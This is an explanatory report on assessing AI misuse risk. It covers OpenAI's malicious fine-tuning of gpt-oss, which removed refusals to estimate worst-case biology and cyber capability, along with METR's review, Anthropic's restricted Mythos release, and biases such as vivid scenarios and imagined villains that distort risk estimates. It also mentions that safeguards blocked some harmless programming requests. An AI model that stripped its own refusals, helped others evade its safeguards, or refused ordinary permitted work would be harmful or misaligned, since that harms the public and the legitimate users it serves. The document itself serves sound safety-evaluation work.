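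The testing budget also affects results. Zhang reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found higher success rates on cyber tasks when it let models generate more text. Earlier tests with small budgets had underestimated what an attacker with a larger one could do. Short tests with human participants can similarly underestimate what an attacker with more time could do, because participants may spend much of the session learning to use the system. Zhang recommends first choosing the attacker, using six attributes, and then giving the testers matching methods. Testers might only try cleverly worded requests if the attacker has basic skills, but they should also retrain the model if the attacker is an expert.

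### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its researchers acted as the attacker and maliciously fine-tuned the model. Developers of earlier open-weight models had mostly measured how often the released version refused unsafe requests. OpenAI's researchers went further because a determined attacker can remove the refusals by further training, as Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*.

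"Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs", OpenAI's study of gpt-oss, assumes an attacker who has technical expertise, can collect specialist data and has a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. The attacker is also good at reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful answers, but can't train a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. This restriction makes sense for a study of marginal risk, since anyone who could build an equivalent model would have little need for OpenAI's.

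The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model could keep its general abilities. They then trained one version for biology, using specialist data and practice in searching the web, and another for cybersecurity. They left out the third danger that OpenAI tracks, AI that improves itself, because they thought the model was far from the threshold and further training was unlikely to change that.

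A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold in biology if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The study therefore involves two imagined people, a skilled engineer who retrains the model and a novice who uses the result. This combination is reasonable for open weights because an engineer can publish a retrained model for anyone to download. People had already published versions of other open-weight models with the refusals removed.

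For comparison, the researchers used three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, and OpenAI's closed model o3. In biology they tested a version of o3 trained not to refuse, to approximate what an attacker might get from the public version by evading its safeguards. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High. The biology tests covered knowledge and troubleshooting, and OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), published with the release, gives expert scores for most of them.

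| Biology test | Human score for comparison | Retrained gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|
| Long questions about biological threats | About 20% | Higher |
| Virology troubleshooting | 40% (average) | Higher |
| Practical knowledge, multiple choice | 63% (80th percentile of experts); 80% (experts' most common answers) | Between the two |
| Errors in published laboratory procedures | 42% (median expert) | Lower |
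| Errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | 36.4% (80th percentile of experts) | Lower |

The model did well when it could answer from written knowledge but fell short when it had to work out why an experiment had failed. Before the retraining, it scored close to zero on the long questions because it refused to answer them, so testing only the released version would have missed how well it could answer them.

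Wallace and colleagues found that the retrained model scored one percentage point higher than o3 on practical knowledge and lower on their other biology tests. In separate tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, it performed about as well as o3 and roughly three to five points better than DeepSeek's model with web access. On most of OpenAI's biology tests, at least one existing open-weight model scored as well or nearly as well as gpt-oss had before it was retrained. The researchers concluded that the release might add a small amount of new biological capability but would not significantly advance the frontier.

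The cyber version improved much less. The researchers trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which a contestant breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find hidden text, and kept the professional-level challenges for the final test. Its score on those rose by less than the margin of error and ended three percentage points below o3's. None of the models could complete an attack on any of five simulated networks without help.

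The model failed mostly because it wasted time on slow commands, misused its tools and abandoned promising approaches too soon, rather than because it lacked knowledge of hacking. It had never refused these tasks, so removing refusals made no difference, and web searches helped it make progress only 4% of the time. The researchers also tried other methods, such as letting it choose the best of several possible next steps, but none raised the score by more than four points.

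The researchers then estimated how much an attacker could gain from repeated tries alone. Extrapolating from their results, they calculated that the model would need 367 tries to solve 75% of the professional challenges. OpenAI's standard measure for these challenges allows twelve. A well-funded group searching for flaws in a copy of some software might manage 367 tries, but an intruder on a live system would probably attract attention first. In biology, taking the most common of many answers did not improve the scores.

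OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, reviewed the tests and concluded that even the retrained model did not reach High in either domain. The results contributed to the decision to release the original model.

### METR's review

OpenAI asked outside experts to criticise the method before the release. One of them, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, made 17 recommendations. OpenAI says it adopted nine, but METR's table lists eight as implemented. METR considered six of the 17 urgent and judged that OpenAI had implemented five of those and partly addressed the sixth.

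The unresolved recommendation was that OpenAI publish clear criteria for classifying a model as High. OpenAI replied that it made a "holistic" decision based on test results, threat models, safeguards and other evidence. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said that it had set internal thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but did not disclose them or the reasons for them.

Without the criteria, an outsider can't tell how high a score on ProtocolQA, the test on published laboratory procedures, would have stopped the release. This gap is serious because o3 had already scored above the experts on the other three of four earlier biology tests, so a model's ProtocolQA result could be especially important in deciding whether the model counted as High. METR found that an early version of ProtocolQA had overestimated performance, and OpenAI corrected it and retested all the models.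 One reviewer wanted OpenAI to drop ProtocolQA from its criteria because it covered real troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI declined, saying that no other test gave the same information.

METR's approval also had a narrow scope. OpenAI accepted only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 working days, and did not ask METR to judge whether the model should be released. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement that required OpenAI's approval of what METR published. METR says that OpenAI requested one deletion and that this did not change METR's conclusions. The review is good evidence that independent specialists examined the method and that OpenAI improved it, but it is not an independent finding that the release was safe.

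### What an upper bound can establish

OpenAI did not estimate how many people would misuse gpt-oss, and an upper-bound test does not require that estimate. If a model gives even the strongest attacker no useful help, it should not make weaker attackers more likely to succeed either.

This reasoning holds only if the strongest attacker clearly fails. If that attacker has a one in a thousand chance of success, a thousand equally good attempts would produce one success on average, so the developer would still have to consider how many attackers there are.

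Developers learn much less about the risk when the attacker in a test succeeds than when the attacker fails. If OpenAI's best engineers had gotten gpt-oss to give excellent instructions for making a weapon, the company might have had good reason to withhold the model, but it still would not have known how likely an attack was.

The argument also depends on the tested attacker being at least as capable as everybody else in every way that matters. OpenAI's engineers were probably better at training models than almost any terrorist group. But a microbiologist with a private laboratory has other advantages, which the researchers could not include in a test made up mainly of written questions and answers. They acknowledge that most of their tests were harmless substitutes for the difficult steps in a biological attack.

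A model may also fail a test because the testers missed a better method. OpenAI describes the biology tests as an attempt to find the model's upper limit, yet says that its capture-the-flag results are probably lower bounds, because better tools or techniques could raise them. Both descriptions can be right, because testers may get more out of the model than most attackers would have in 2025 and still fall short of what it can do. For this reason, the machine-learning professor David Krueger told a committee of the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe.

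Wallace and colleagues list several ways in which they may have fallen short. Their training data were limited, their software tools were simple, and an attacker might gain something by training the model on the biological material that OpenAI had filtered out. They thought large gains from this were unlikely, because gpt-oss did about as well in biology as a similar OpenAI model trained on more biology. Their attacker also had a limited budget. METR gives an example that the study did not consider, in which a biology start-up retrains the model extensively for legitimate research and then publishes the weights. Such a company might have more resources than OpenAI's attacker and no wish to harm anyone, but malicious people could then use its model.

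The researchers compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, but did not give these rivals the same malicious training. The rivals' scores therefore underestimate how dangerous those models could be in the worst case. This probably made gpt-oss look worse by comparison, which strengthens the conclusion that its release added little.

Assessing marginal risk one release at a time can also mislead developers. If every new open-weight model is only slightly more capable than the last, each developer can truthfully say that its release adds little, even as the total danger grows. Wallace and colleagues therefore advise developers to consider absolute risk as well. Anthropic avoids part of the problem in its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons by comparing a model with a world that has only the best AI of 2023, a baseline that doesn't rise with each release.

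An upper bound on what an attacker could do with an open-weight model becomes less reliable with age. Even though the weights stay the same, an attacker in 2026 can apply methods and data that OpenAI didn't have in 2025. Comparisons with other open-weight models go out of date even faster. Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out while OpenAI was still testing, too late for SecureBio's part of the study, and they changed how much gpt-oss would add to what was already available.

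Later open-weight models need their own tests, because the reassuring result for gpt-oss doesn't apply to a stronger model. Zhang reports that Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, set records for searching and browsing the web, and OpenAI's researchers attributed most of their improvement in biology to web browsing and the removal of refusals. These findings are a reason to run the same kind of test on Kimi K2.5, but they don't predict the result.

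Companies that keep their weights private can apply the same logic to their safeguards. They pay outsiders to look for jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to answer requests it should refuse. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of building a method that would find at least as much as the hundreds of participants in its reward programme combined. It expected to need this against more sophisticated attackers, eventually including large state-sponsored teams. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company reached the goal in October, with an automated system that it compared with outsiders' attacks on its biological-weapons classifiers. The crowd is a sensible standard for a test meant to represent the strongest attacker, because many moderately skilled people can find weaknesses that one expert team overlooks, but matching the crowd does not show that the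 system can match a state.

### The restricted release of Claude Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld a model called Claude Mythos Preview from the public because it was worried about cyberattacks. The model was good at finding vulnerabilities, which are software flaws that an intruder can exploit. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic instead gave the model to a small group of organisations that look after widely used software. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access to More Defenders* describes the aim as giving defenders time to find and repair flaws. Restricting access makes sense for this purpose if attackers would otherwise get the same ability at about the same time.

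Which attackers Anthropic had in mind is less clear. Zhang's survey found no description of a cyber attacker in the company's policies that month. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) refers to "malicious actors" in general, who could use a security team's skills to exploit the flaws the team is trying to fix. When Anthropic (2026) launched the Cyber Mission, a wider programme for defenders, in October, it referred more specifically to state-sponsored groups, which it said had spent years gaining footholds in important systems. Neither description specifies the attacker's budget, level of skill or number of attempts.

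The choice of attacker affects the case for restriction. Withholding the model from the public would probably do more to hinder a criminal gang that can't find new flaws itself than a state, which has its own specialists and may be able to obtain or develop similar tools.

Restricting access also leaves many legitimate users outside the chosen group, and they have to defend themselves without the best available tool. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that selective access gives AI companies a say in which defenders can use the most advanced capabilities, and makes access to models a competitive advantage in the security industry. OpenAI had a similar programme, so a security firm could depend on the decisions of two suppliers.

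In June the US government blocked access to the successor model, Mythos 5, over national security concerns, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Authorizes Limited Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026). Constantin's *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders* (2026) reports that by 27 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had allowed Anthropic to restore access for trusted defenders, while a related model, Fable 5, remained restricted. The block shows another disadvantage of relying on a hosted model, which is that a developer or a government can withdraw it from attackers and defenders alike.

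Anthropic widened access in stages. In *Expanding Project Glasswing*, it said it planned to add more providers of essential infrastructure, maintainers of critical open-source software and safety testers. It also said that making safeguards both strong and precise enough for a technology with helpful and destructive uses was a major challenge. In August, it added Claude Mythos 5 to its code-scanning product, Claude Security, and created a $35 million fund to help secure open-source software, according to *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. A scanning product lets customers benefit from the model's ability to find flaws without giving them free use of the model.

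In October Anthropic replaced the single level of access in its verification programme with three. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* says that the new levels include access to Mythos 5.1, which the programme had not previously offered, and that customers on paid plans can apply. Security professionals who qualify also face fewer blocks on their work. The models on general release, which by then included Fable 5.1, still block most cyber work. Anthropic describes these safeguards as conservative. Because they assume a malicious user, they also stop some harmless programming requests, and Anthropic says it is trying to reduce that number.

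Verification changes who can use the model but leaves its capabilities the same. In the sum over attackers, it should reduce the number with access and the share of users who intend harm. It is less effective against an attacker who steals a verified user's account or works for a verified organisation. A worst-actor assessment of the programme would therefore have to consider corrupt or careless insiders as well as anonymous members of the public, whom the original restriction kept out.

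Participants in Project Glasswing found many vulnerabilities, but Anthropic said in October that this had not yet reduced cyber risk sufficiently. Many systems remained exposed, and the people responsible for infrastructure and open-source software were short of resources. A defender who finds a flaw still has to confirm and repair it, while an attacker who learns of it in the meantime may only need to confirm it. The number of flaws found is therefore a poor measure of how much security has improved, and it doesn't measure how many attacks the restriction prevented.

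At the end of November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). In the essay announcing the pause, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that whether someone can misuse a model for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on the developer's safeguards and how the developer tests them. The same day, Anthropic continued to expand access for selected defenders, announcing that approved security teams in the US public sector could use the newer Mythos 5.2 through a cloud service for government customers (Anthropic, 2026, *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders*).

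## How vivid scenarios raise probability estimates

Assessors often read or write a description of an attack just before estimating how many people would misuse a model and how often they would succeed. Experiments since the 1970s show that such a description can raise the estimate even when it contains no evidence that an attack is coming.

### How a story comes to feel likely

Suppose an assessor reads about a dismissed laboratory technician who blames his employer, downloads an open-weight model and spends a winter following its advice until he is ready to attack. The assessor can picture this man, whereas "somebody misuses a model" brings no image to mind. People tend to judge an event likely if examples or images of it come to mind easily, a habit called the availability heuristic. It often works because common things are usually easy to recall, but it misleads people when something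 other than frequency, such as news coverage or good writing, makes the image easy to form.

In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) demonstrated this by asking one group how many seven-letter words ending in "ing" they would expect in four pages of a novel, and another group how many seven-letter words with "n" as the sixth letter. The median answers were 13.4 and 4.7. Every word of the first kind is also of the second kind, so the true count of the second can't be smaller, but words ending in "ing" are much easier to think of.

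The technician's story also supplies causes. His dismissal explains his grudge, and the grudge explains why he keeps working all winter. Because each step makes the next seem natural, the assessor may judge how well the steps fit together and forget to ask how often the whole sequence would occur. If there are six steps, and each has an 80% chance once the previous ones have happened, the whole sequence has about a 26% chance of happening.

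A vivid scenario also leads people to overlook the ways a plan could fail. The technician might lose interest, run out of money, misunderstand the advice or attract the attention of the police. Tversky and Kahneman note that thinking in scenarios biases people towards expecting success, which consists of a few likely steps, over failure, which can come about in many ways that are each unlikely. No single failure makes as good a story as success, even though failure is almost three times as likely in the six-step example.

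### The invasion of Poland

The chance that two things both happen can't exceed the chance that either one happens. This is the conjunction rule:

P(A and B) ≤ P(B)

The probability that A and B both happen cannot exceed the probability that B happens, because every case in which both happen is also a case in which B happens. Adding a detail to a scenario therefore either lowers its probability or leaves it unchanged. Judging the more detailed version to be more probable is the conjunction fallacy.

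In July 1982 Tversky and Kahneman tested 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations sometime in 1983. The other group estimated the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations. The table gives each group's average answer, along with the averages for a second question at the congress and for a question from a similar study of Canadian students. The averages are geometric means, which suit estimates that range over several powers of ten.

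| Outcome | Added cause | Estimate for the outcome alone | Estimate for the cause and the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break in US–Soviet relations | Invasion of Poland | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| 30% fall in US oil consumption | Dramatic rise in oil prices | 0.22% | 0.36% |
| North American flood that drowns over 1,000 people | Earthquake in California | 2.2% | 3.1% |

Relations could also break down without an invasion of Poland. The averages in the first row cannot both be right, because they imply that the chance of a break without an invasion is minus 0.33%.

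Vivid scenarios seem to raise probability estimates in large part because their details are causally linked. Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 students whether a man picked at random from a health survey was more likely to have had a heart attack, or to have had a heart attack and be over 55. The second can't be more likely, but 58% chose it. When the researchers changed the question so that one man had the heart attack and an unrelated man was over 55, the error rate fell to 29%.

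Adding a motive has a similar effect. In another experiment, students read about a secretive businessman with a conviction for smuggling and ranked several possible conclusions of a police investigation. In one group, 23% thought it more likely that he had killed an employee than that he was a drug addict. The share was 50% in the other group, for whom the possible conclusion was that he had killed an employee "to prevent him from talking to the police". Tversky and Kahneman found that a motive tends to raise the estimate if it explains the act, seems fairly likely in itself and would not have occurred to the reader immediately. A writer who wants a convincing attack scenario will look for a motive of this kind.

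Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people start from an easier question, how likely the outcome would be if the cause occurred. In an invented example, an assessor might think that a skilled and determined group using a certain model would have a 30% chance of success, and that there is a 1% chance such a group will make an attempt this year. The chance of a successful attack this year is then 0.3%. But a scenario begins with the group already at work, so 30% is the number that comes to mind.

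### Whether the judges were wrong

Critics accept that people give these answers but dispute that the answers are mistakes. The best-known disputed case is Linda, a character Tversky and Kahneman invented. She is 31, outspoken and bright, studied philosophy and cared deeply about social justice. Between 80% and 90% of participants thought Linda was more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller.

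Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999), in *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, reply that "probable" has several everyday meanings, including "plausible" and "supported by evidence". Participants expect the description of Linda to be relevant, but it would be irrelevant if the question were only about the mathematics of "and", so they reasonably take the question to be about which statement fits her better. Hertwig and Gigerenzer gave the problem to 18 students in Munich and asked them to explain "probability" to somebody with limited German. Only 7 of the students' 39 paraphrases were mathematical. Fifteen students broke the conjunction rule, and 12 of them gave no mathematical paraphrase.

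The wording of the question affects people's answers. In a version of the heart attack question that asked for percentages, 65% of students gave the combination the higher figure. When Tversky and Kahneman asked how many of 100 men fitted each description, the share fell to 25%. They think this wording helps people see that one group is contained in the other. Hertwig and Gigerenzer attribute the improvement mainly to the word "frequency", which is less ambiguous than "probability".

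Ambiguity can't easily explain all the results, though. Tversky and Kahneman also offered people a bet on one of two sequences of rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. One sequence was red-green-red-red-red, and the other was the same with another green at the end. Of 59 people, 63% preferred the longer sequence, which can't appear unless the shorter one does. The question didn't contain the words "probability" or "and". The forecasters in Istanbul also chose percentages from a list, so they had less reason than the people who judged Linda to think that the question was about plausibility.

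A different reply applies to the Istanbul experiment, where no forecaster saw both versions, so none contradicted himself. Those who read the short version may not have thought of Poland, and the longer version may have reminded the others of a real way for relations to collapse. In that case, the 0.47% might be the better estimate and the 0.14% too low. The experiment shows that the two averages are inconsistent but can't show which is wrong.

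An AI scenario can inform as well as mislead. If it describes a route to harm that the assessor had overlooked, it is sensible to raise the estimate. One check is to ask the assessor for the probability of the harm by any route, then by the route in the scenario. The first figure must be at least as high as the second. An assessor who can't say what they learned from the scenario has little reason to raise either figure.

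The Linda result has been replicated many times, including by its critics. In 2001 Hertwig and Kahneman ran joint experiments with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. Asking for frequencies did not remove the effect by itself. The effect did disappear with Hertwig's preferred phrasing when they took out the unrelated statements usually included in the problem. The Istanbul figures are less certain because they come from a single meeting.

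Philip Tetlock reports in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) that he asked specialists to work through detailed scenarios for the futures of Canada and Japan. Afterwards, the probabilities they gave to mutually exclusive futures added up to well over 100%. The effect was stronger among the more open-minded experts, who were generally the better forecasters, perhaps because they found it easier to imagine each future.

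### Imagining, explaining and naming the parts

People may raise a probability estimate after constructing a story themselves. Shortly before the 1976 US presidential election, the psychologist John Carroll asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. Each group became more inclined to predict the result it had imagined. Lee Ross and colleagues (1977) gave people a psychiatric patient's history and asked them to write an explanation of a later event, such as a suicide. Those who did thought the event more likely, even if they knew from the start that the event was hypothetical.

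How easily people can imagine an event seems to affect their estimate of its probability more than whether they imagine it at all. In 1985 Steven Sherman and colleagues asked students to imagine catching an invented disease. When its symptoms were familiar, such as headaches and muscle aches, the students thought themselves more likely to catch it than students who had only read about it. When the symptoms were hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver, trying to imagine them lowered the estimate. These studies used different tasks and found effects in the same direction, but most participants were students who knew little about the events and had nothing at stake.

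Splitting an event into named parts has a similar effect. Support theory, which Tversky and Derek Koehler published in 1994, holds that people judge descriptions of events, so that two descriptions of the same event can receive different probabilities. If s(A) is the strength of evidence that a description A brings to mind, the judged probability of A rather than B is

P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

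People usually think of fewer possibilities when given a general description than when given its parts separately. Tversky and Koehler asked students about the cause of a randomly chosen death in the United States. Those who judged "natural causes" as a whole put the chance at 58%. Others put heart disease at 22%, cancer at 18% and other natural causes at 33%, for a total of 73%.

Later researchers have reproduced this effect with doctors and other specialists. But Sloman and colleagues found in 2004 that naming unusual examples can lower an estimate, probably because readers take the examples as typical and find them unconvincing. A long list of threats therefore doesn't necessarily produce a high total. When a list does raise the total, the psychological findings don't show whether the higher estimate is more accurate or exaggerated.

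One developer might ask assessors for the chance that anybody causes a mass-casualty attack with its AI model. Another might ask separately about terrorists, lone individuals, criminal gangs and states, and add the answers. Support theory predicts that the second developer will get a higher figure, even if the models and the assessors' knowledge are the same.

### Flight insurance and terrorism

People show the same inconsistency in how much they would pay for insurance. In *Framing, Probability Distortions, and Insurance Decisions*, Johnson, Hershey and colleagues (1993) asked people about hypothetical policies, with results summarised in *Rediscovering Risk* (Johnson, 2004). For $100,000 of life insurance on a flight to London, people would pay an average of $14.12 if the policy covered only terrorism, but $12.13 if it covered death from any cause, even though the second policy also covers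 terrorism.

The gap was wider for hospital insurance. People offered $89.10 for cover against disease and $69.55 for cover against accidents, but only $41.53 for a policy covering hospital stays for any reason. Hospital treatment lacks terrorism's drama, so fear can't be the whole explanation; the phrase "any reason" also gives people nothing definite to imagine.

The participants in these studies weren't spending real money, and what people would pay for a policy depends on how much they dislike risk as well as how likely they think a loss is. Even so, $14.12 would be a fair price for the terrorism policy only if about one such passenger in 7,000 died in an attack. Johnson and colleagues also give examples from real insurance markets, which suggest similar distortions affect actual purchases.

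### Probability neglect

A vivid danger can change people's probability estimates through availability, and it can also lead them to pay little attention to the estimates they already have. Cass Sunstein calls the second effect probability neglect. In *Terrorism and Probability Neglect* (Sunstein, 2003), he argues that strong emotions draw attention to how bad an outcome is and away from how likely it is. He thinks terrorists understand this and can produce public fear far greater than the expected harm.

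Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee tested the effect by asking people how much they would pay to avoid either a $20 penalty or a short, painful but harmless electric shock. The table gives the median payments.

| Outcome | Payment to avoid a 1% chance | Payment to avoid a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| $20 penalty | $1 | $18 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 |

The chance of harm rose 99-fold in both rows, but the payment to avoid the shock rose by less than half. Emotion may not be the only reason, since people can multiply a $20 loss by its probability but have no obvious price to use for a shock.

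Sunstein's own experiment was closer to a policy decision. He asked 83 law students how much they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. Some were told the risk was one in a million and others one in 100,000, and half of them also read a gruesome description of the cancer. The tenfold increase in risk raised the average payment from $71 to $194 without the gruesome description and from $133 to $241 with it. The increase was smaller with the gruesome description, as Sunstein had predicted, but the difference between the two increases was not statistically significant.

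There is stronger evidence that people respond too little to differences between small probabilities in general. Howard Kunreuther and colleagues found that people would pay about the same to insure against risks of one in 100,000, one in a million and one in ten million. Many people don't even look for information about probabilities. *High Stakes Decision Making* describes a study in which only 22% of participants did so when they evaluated risky management decisions.

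Many guesses about the share of users who would attempt a catastrophe are very small. An official may see one in a million and one in ten million alike as "small but not zero", despite the tenfold difference. A person who neglects probabilities in this way may have a good estimate and not use it, unlike someone who follows maximin because no probabilities are reliable.

### Movie-plot threats

Vivid scenarios can also distort the choice of defences. In *Terrorists Don't Do Movie Plots* (2005), the security specialist Bruce Schneier complains that officials defend against specific plots, such as anthrax spread from crop dusters, when the threat is much broader. The authorities banned small blades from aircraft after the attackers of 11 September 2001 used them, and made passengers take off their shoes after a man hid a bomb in his.

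A defence against a specific plot helps only if the attacker chooses that plot. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a terrorist attack this year, an attack would do $1 billion of damage, and attackers have 50 equally attractive plots. A perfect defence against one plot then saves an expected $2 million. If three quarters of the attackers it blocks switch to another plot and succeed, the expected saving falls to $500,000. An official who vividly imagines the plot and thinks it accounts for half of all attacks would value the same defence at $50 million.

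Schneier would spend security money on intelligence, investigation and emergency response, which are useful whatever attack terrorists choose. He says officials often don't because visible measures help them politically, and because the public judges the people in charge of a target by what happened to that target. If officials protect one tunnel and terrorists bomb another, the public will think those officials did their job.

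Schneier's argument is weaker if attackers can't easily change their plans. *Movie-Plot Threats in the Guardian* says attackers lose nothing by switching targets. That may be roughly right for somebody with a bomb and a choice of crowded places, but a group that has spent two years on one biological method would lose more by switching. In *Tactics, Targets, and Objectives*, Schneier accepts specific defences if they are worth their cost, as with stronger cockpit doors, or if attackers use the same tactic repeatedly.

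An AI developer could make a similar mistake by building a filter around the exact attack in a memorable scenario. An attacker who had a different plan, or described the same plan in other words, might never trigger it. The scenario is more useful if the developer uses it to find steps that many other attacks would also need, and adds safeguards at those steps.

### Dangers that nobody has pictured

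People may also underrate dangers they can't picture. Hogarth (2002), in *Insurance and safety after September 11, 2001*, gives the example of Concorde, the supersonic airliner. It flew commercially for about 25 years without a fatal accident, and each safe flight strengthened the belief that it was safe. After a crash of a kind that nobody had imagined, engineers had to make substantial changes to fix a weakness that had been there all along.

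Incomplete lists make this worse. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of reasons a car might fail to start, including a category for "all other problems". People assigned that category about 8% of failures. Another group saw the diagram with several major causes removed. Those causes now belonged under "all other problems", so its share should have risen to about 47%, but the group gave it only 14%. Even experienced mechanics largely overlooked the missing causes.

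People may also treat a small risk as no risk. *High Stakes Decision Making* cites experiments in which many participants offered nothing for insurance against an unlikely loss, apparently because they thought it would not happen to them. An assessor may therefore overestimate the probability of one vivid catastrophe and assign no probability to a dozen less vivid ones. Whether the total is too high or too low depends on how the overestimate compares with the sum of the omitted probabilities.

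Nancy Kanwisher, whom Hertwig and Gigerenzer quote, made a similar complaint about US security policy in 1989. She thought extreme scenarios had displaced "less flashy but more likely ones". In AI misuse, the scenario of a single terrorist with a pathogen could similarly draw attention away from ordinary fraud. But a dramatic scenario can also alert people to a neglected danger, as the drug-discovery exercise of 2021 did.

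### Evidence from judgements about AI

There is little direct evidence that these effects distort AI risk assessments. The closest parallel to the Istanbul result is a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts. The 149 people asked for the chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power gave a median answer of 5%. Another 162 were asked for the chance that humans' inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome, and their median was 10%. The second event is one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more probable than the first.

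The resemblance may be partly accidental. AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that each question goes to only between 5% and 50% of respondents, so different people answered the two questions. Many people also give round numbers, so a few answers can double the median of a group split almost evenly between 5% or less and 10% or more. And the second question names a cause but doesn't tell a story. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticises the framing of the extinction question in the group's next survey, in which half of the respondents again gave 5% or more, but it doesn't test how the answers would change with a different question.

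The format of a probability can strongly affect how people judge a risk. When the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed the public about extinction risks, the median estimate was about six orders of magnitude lower if people answered in odds instead of percentages. A change of format can also make people more cautious. In a study Hogarth describes, experienced forensic psychologists decided whether to discharge a patient from a mental hospital. When they read that 20 out of 100 similar patients had reoffended, 41% refused, compared with 21% when they read that the chance was 20%. Perhaps "20 out of 100" made them picture 20 violent people.

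A direct test would give two groups of assessors the same evaluation results for a model, add a detailed attack scenario for one group, and ask both to estimate the chance of a serious attack by any route. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison for AI misuse, even in the surveys and forecasts of 2025 and 2026. The claim that vivid scenarios inflate AI assessors' estimates is therefore an inference from general psychology. The inference is reasonable because professional forecasters and political experts have shown similar effects, and assessors of AI misuse have few past attacks to check their estimates against. The size of any bias is unknown, but it may be smaller where assessors estimate each factor separately, or where the person who writes the scenario doesn't make the estimate.

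In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) include the availability heuristic in a checklist for safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. In an example about cyber misuse, they suggest checking whether developers have considered risks and methods beyond those that immediately come to mind, and adding at least one threat not discussed in the literature. This helps developers avoid overlooking a danger, but it doesn't stop them from overestimating one that is widely discussed.

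The conjunction rule also applies to reassuring arguments. Barrett and colleagues worked through a small part of a safety case with seven components, all of which had to hold. To be 95% confident in the conclusion, they needed about 99.3% confidence in each component. A developer that finds every step of its safety argument convincing can therefore be too confident in the whole argument, just as a reader who finds every step of an attack plausible can be too confident that the whole attack would work.

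## How picturing a villain skews the estimate

Most attack scenarios have a villain, and picturing that person can distort an estimate in ways that picturing a flood or an engine failure would not. The label "villain bias", which is not a standard term in psychology, covers several of these distortions, which can occur separately. Psychologists have measured two of them: people judge deliberate harm to be larger than identical accidental harm, and they expect others to react more harmfully than those others say they would. The rest are inferences about how assessors reason. Assessors may give one attacker several traits that seldom occur together, assume this attacker will choose the weapon the model helps with, and overlook harms that nobody intends.

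### Deliberate harm looks larger

In *Intentional Harms Are Worse, Even When They're Not* (2013), the psychologists Daniel Ames and Susan Fiske asked people to judge the damage from events that differed only in their cause. In one experiment, 80 people read about a chief executive whose bad investment reduced his employees' pay. Some read that he had made a mistake, and others that he had done it on purpose to make them work harder for future profits. The employees lost the same amount either way, but Scientific American's *A "Blame Bias" Distorts Our Judgment* reports that the second group rated the harm 39% higher.

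A rating of harm is vague, and some readers may have included the insult of being cheated. The next experiment used a question with a correct answer. Its 55 participants read about a water shortage and then briefly saw a list of the losses, such as $600 of ruined crops. The losses came to $2,862. People who thought the shortage was accidental estimated the total at $2,753 on average, which is 4% too low. Those who thought a man had deliberately diverted the river estimated it at $5,120, which is 79% too high.

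Scientific American describes the comparison in this experiment as an accidental diversion of the river, whereas the Association for Psychological Science's *Intent to Harm* describes it as a drought. If it was a drought, part of the difference may come from having a person to blame at all, whether or not he meant harm. The experiment with the chief executive avoids this problem because the same man caused the loss in both versions.

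The overestimate persisted when the researchers paid people for accuracy, and when participants could punish the man by entering punitive damages separately from the losses. The wish to blame somebody statistically accounted for the whole effect. Ames and Fiske (2015), in *Perceived intent motivates people to magnify observed harms*, measured that wish more directly by letting people choose what to do next. After reading about deliberate harm, participants chose blaming and punishing over other appealing tasks, and they kept at it more persistently than people who had read about unintentional harm.

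Intent can also change how people see the victim. Researchers at Harvard and the University of Pennsylvania asked people to read about a nurse who cut off the food supply of a patient in a persistent vegetative state. Readers credited the patient with more mental abilities if the nurse had done it on purpose.

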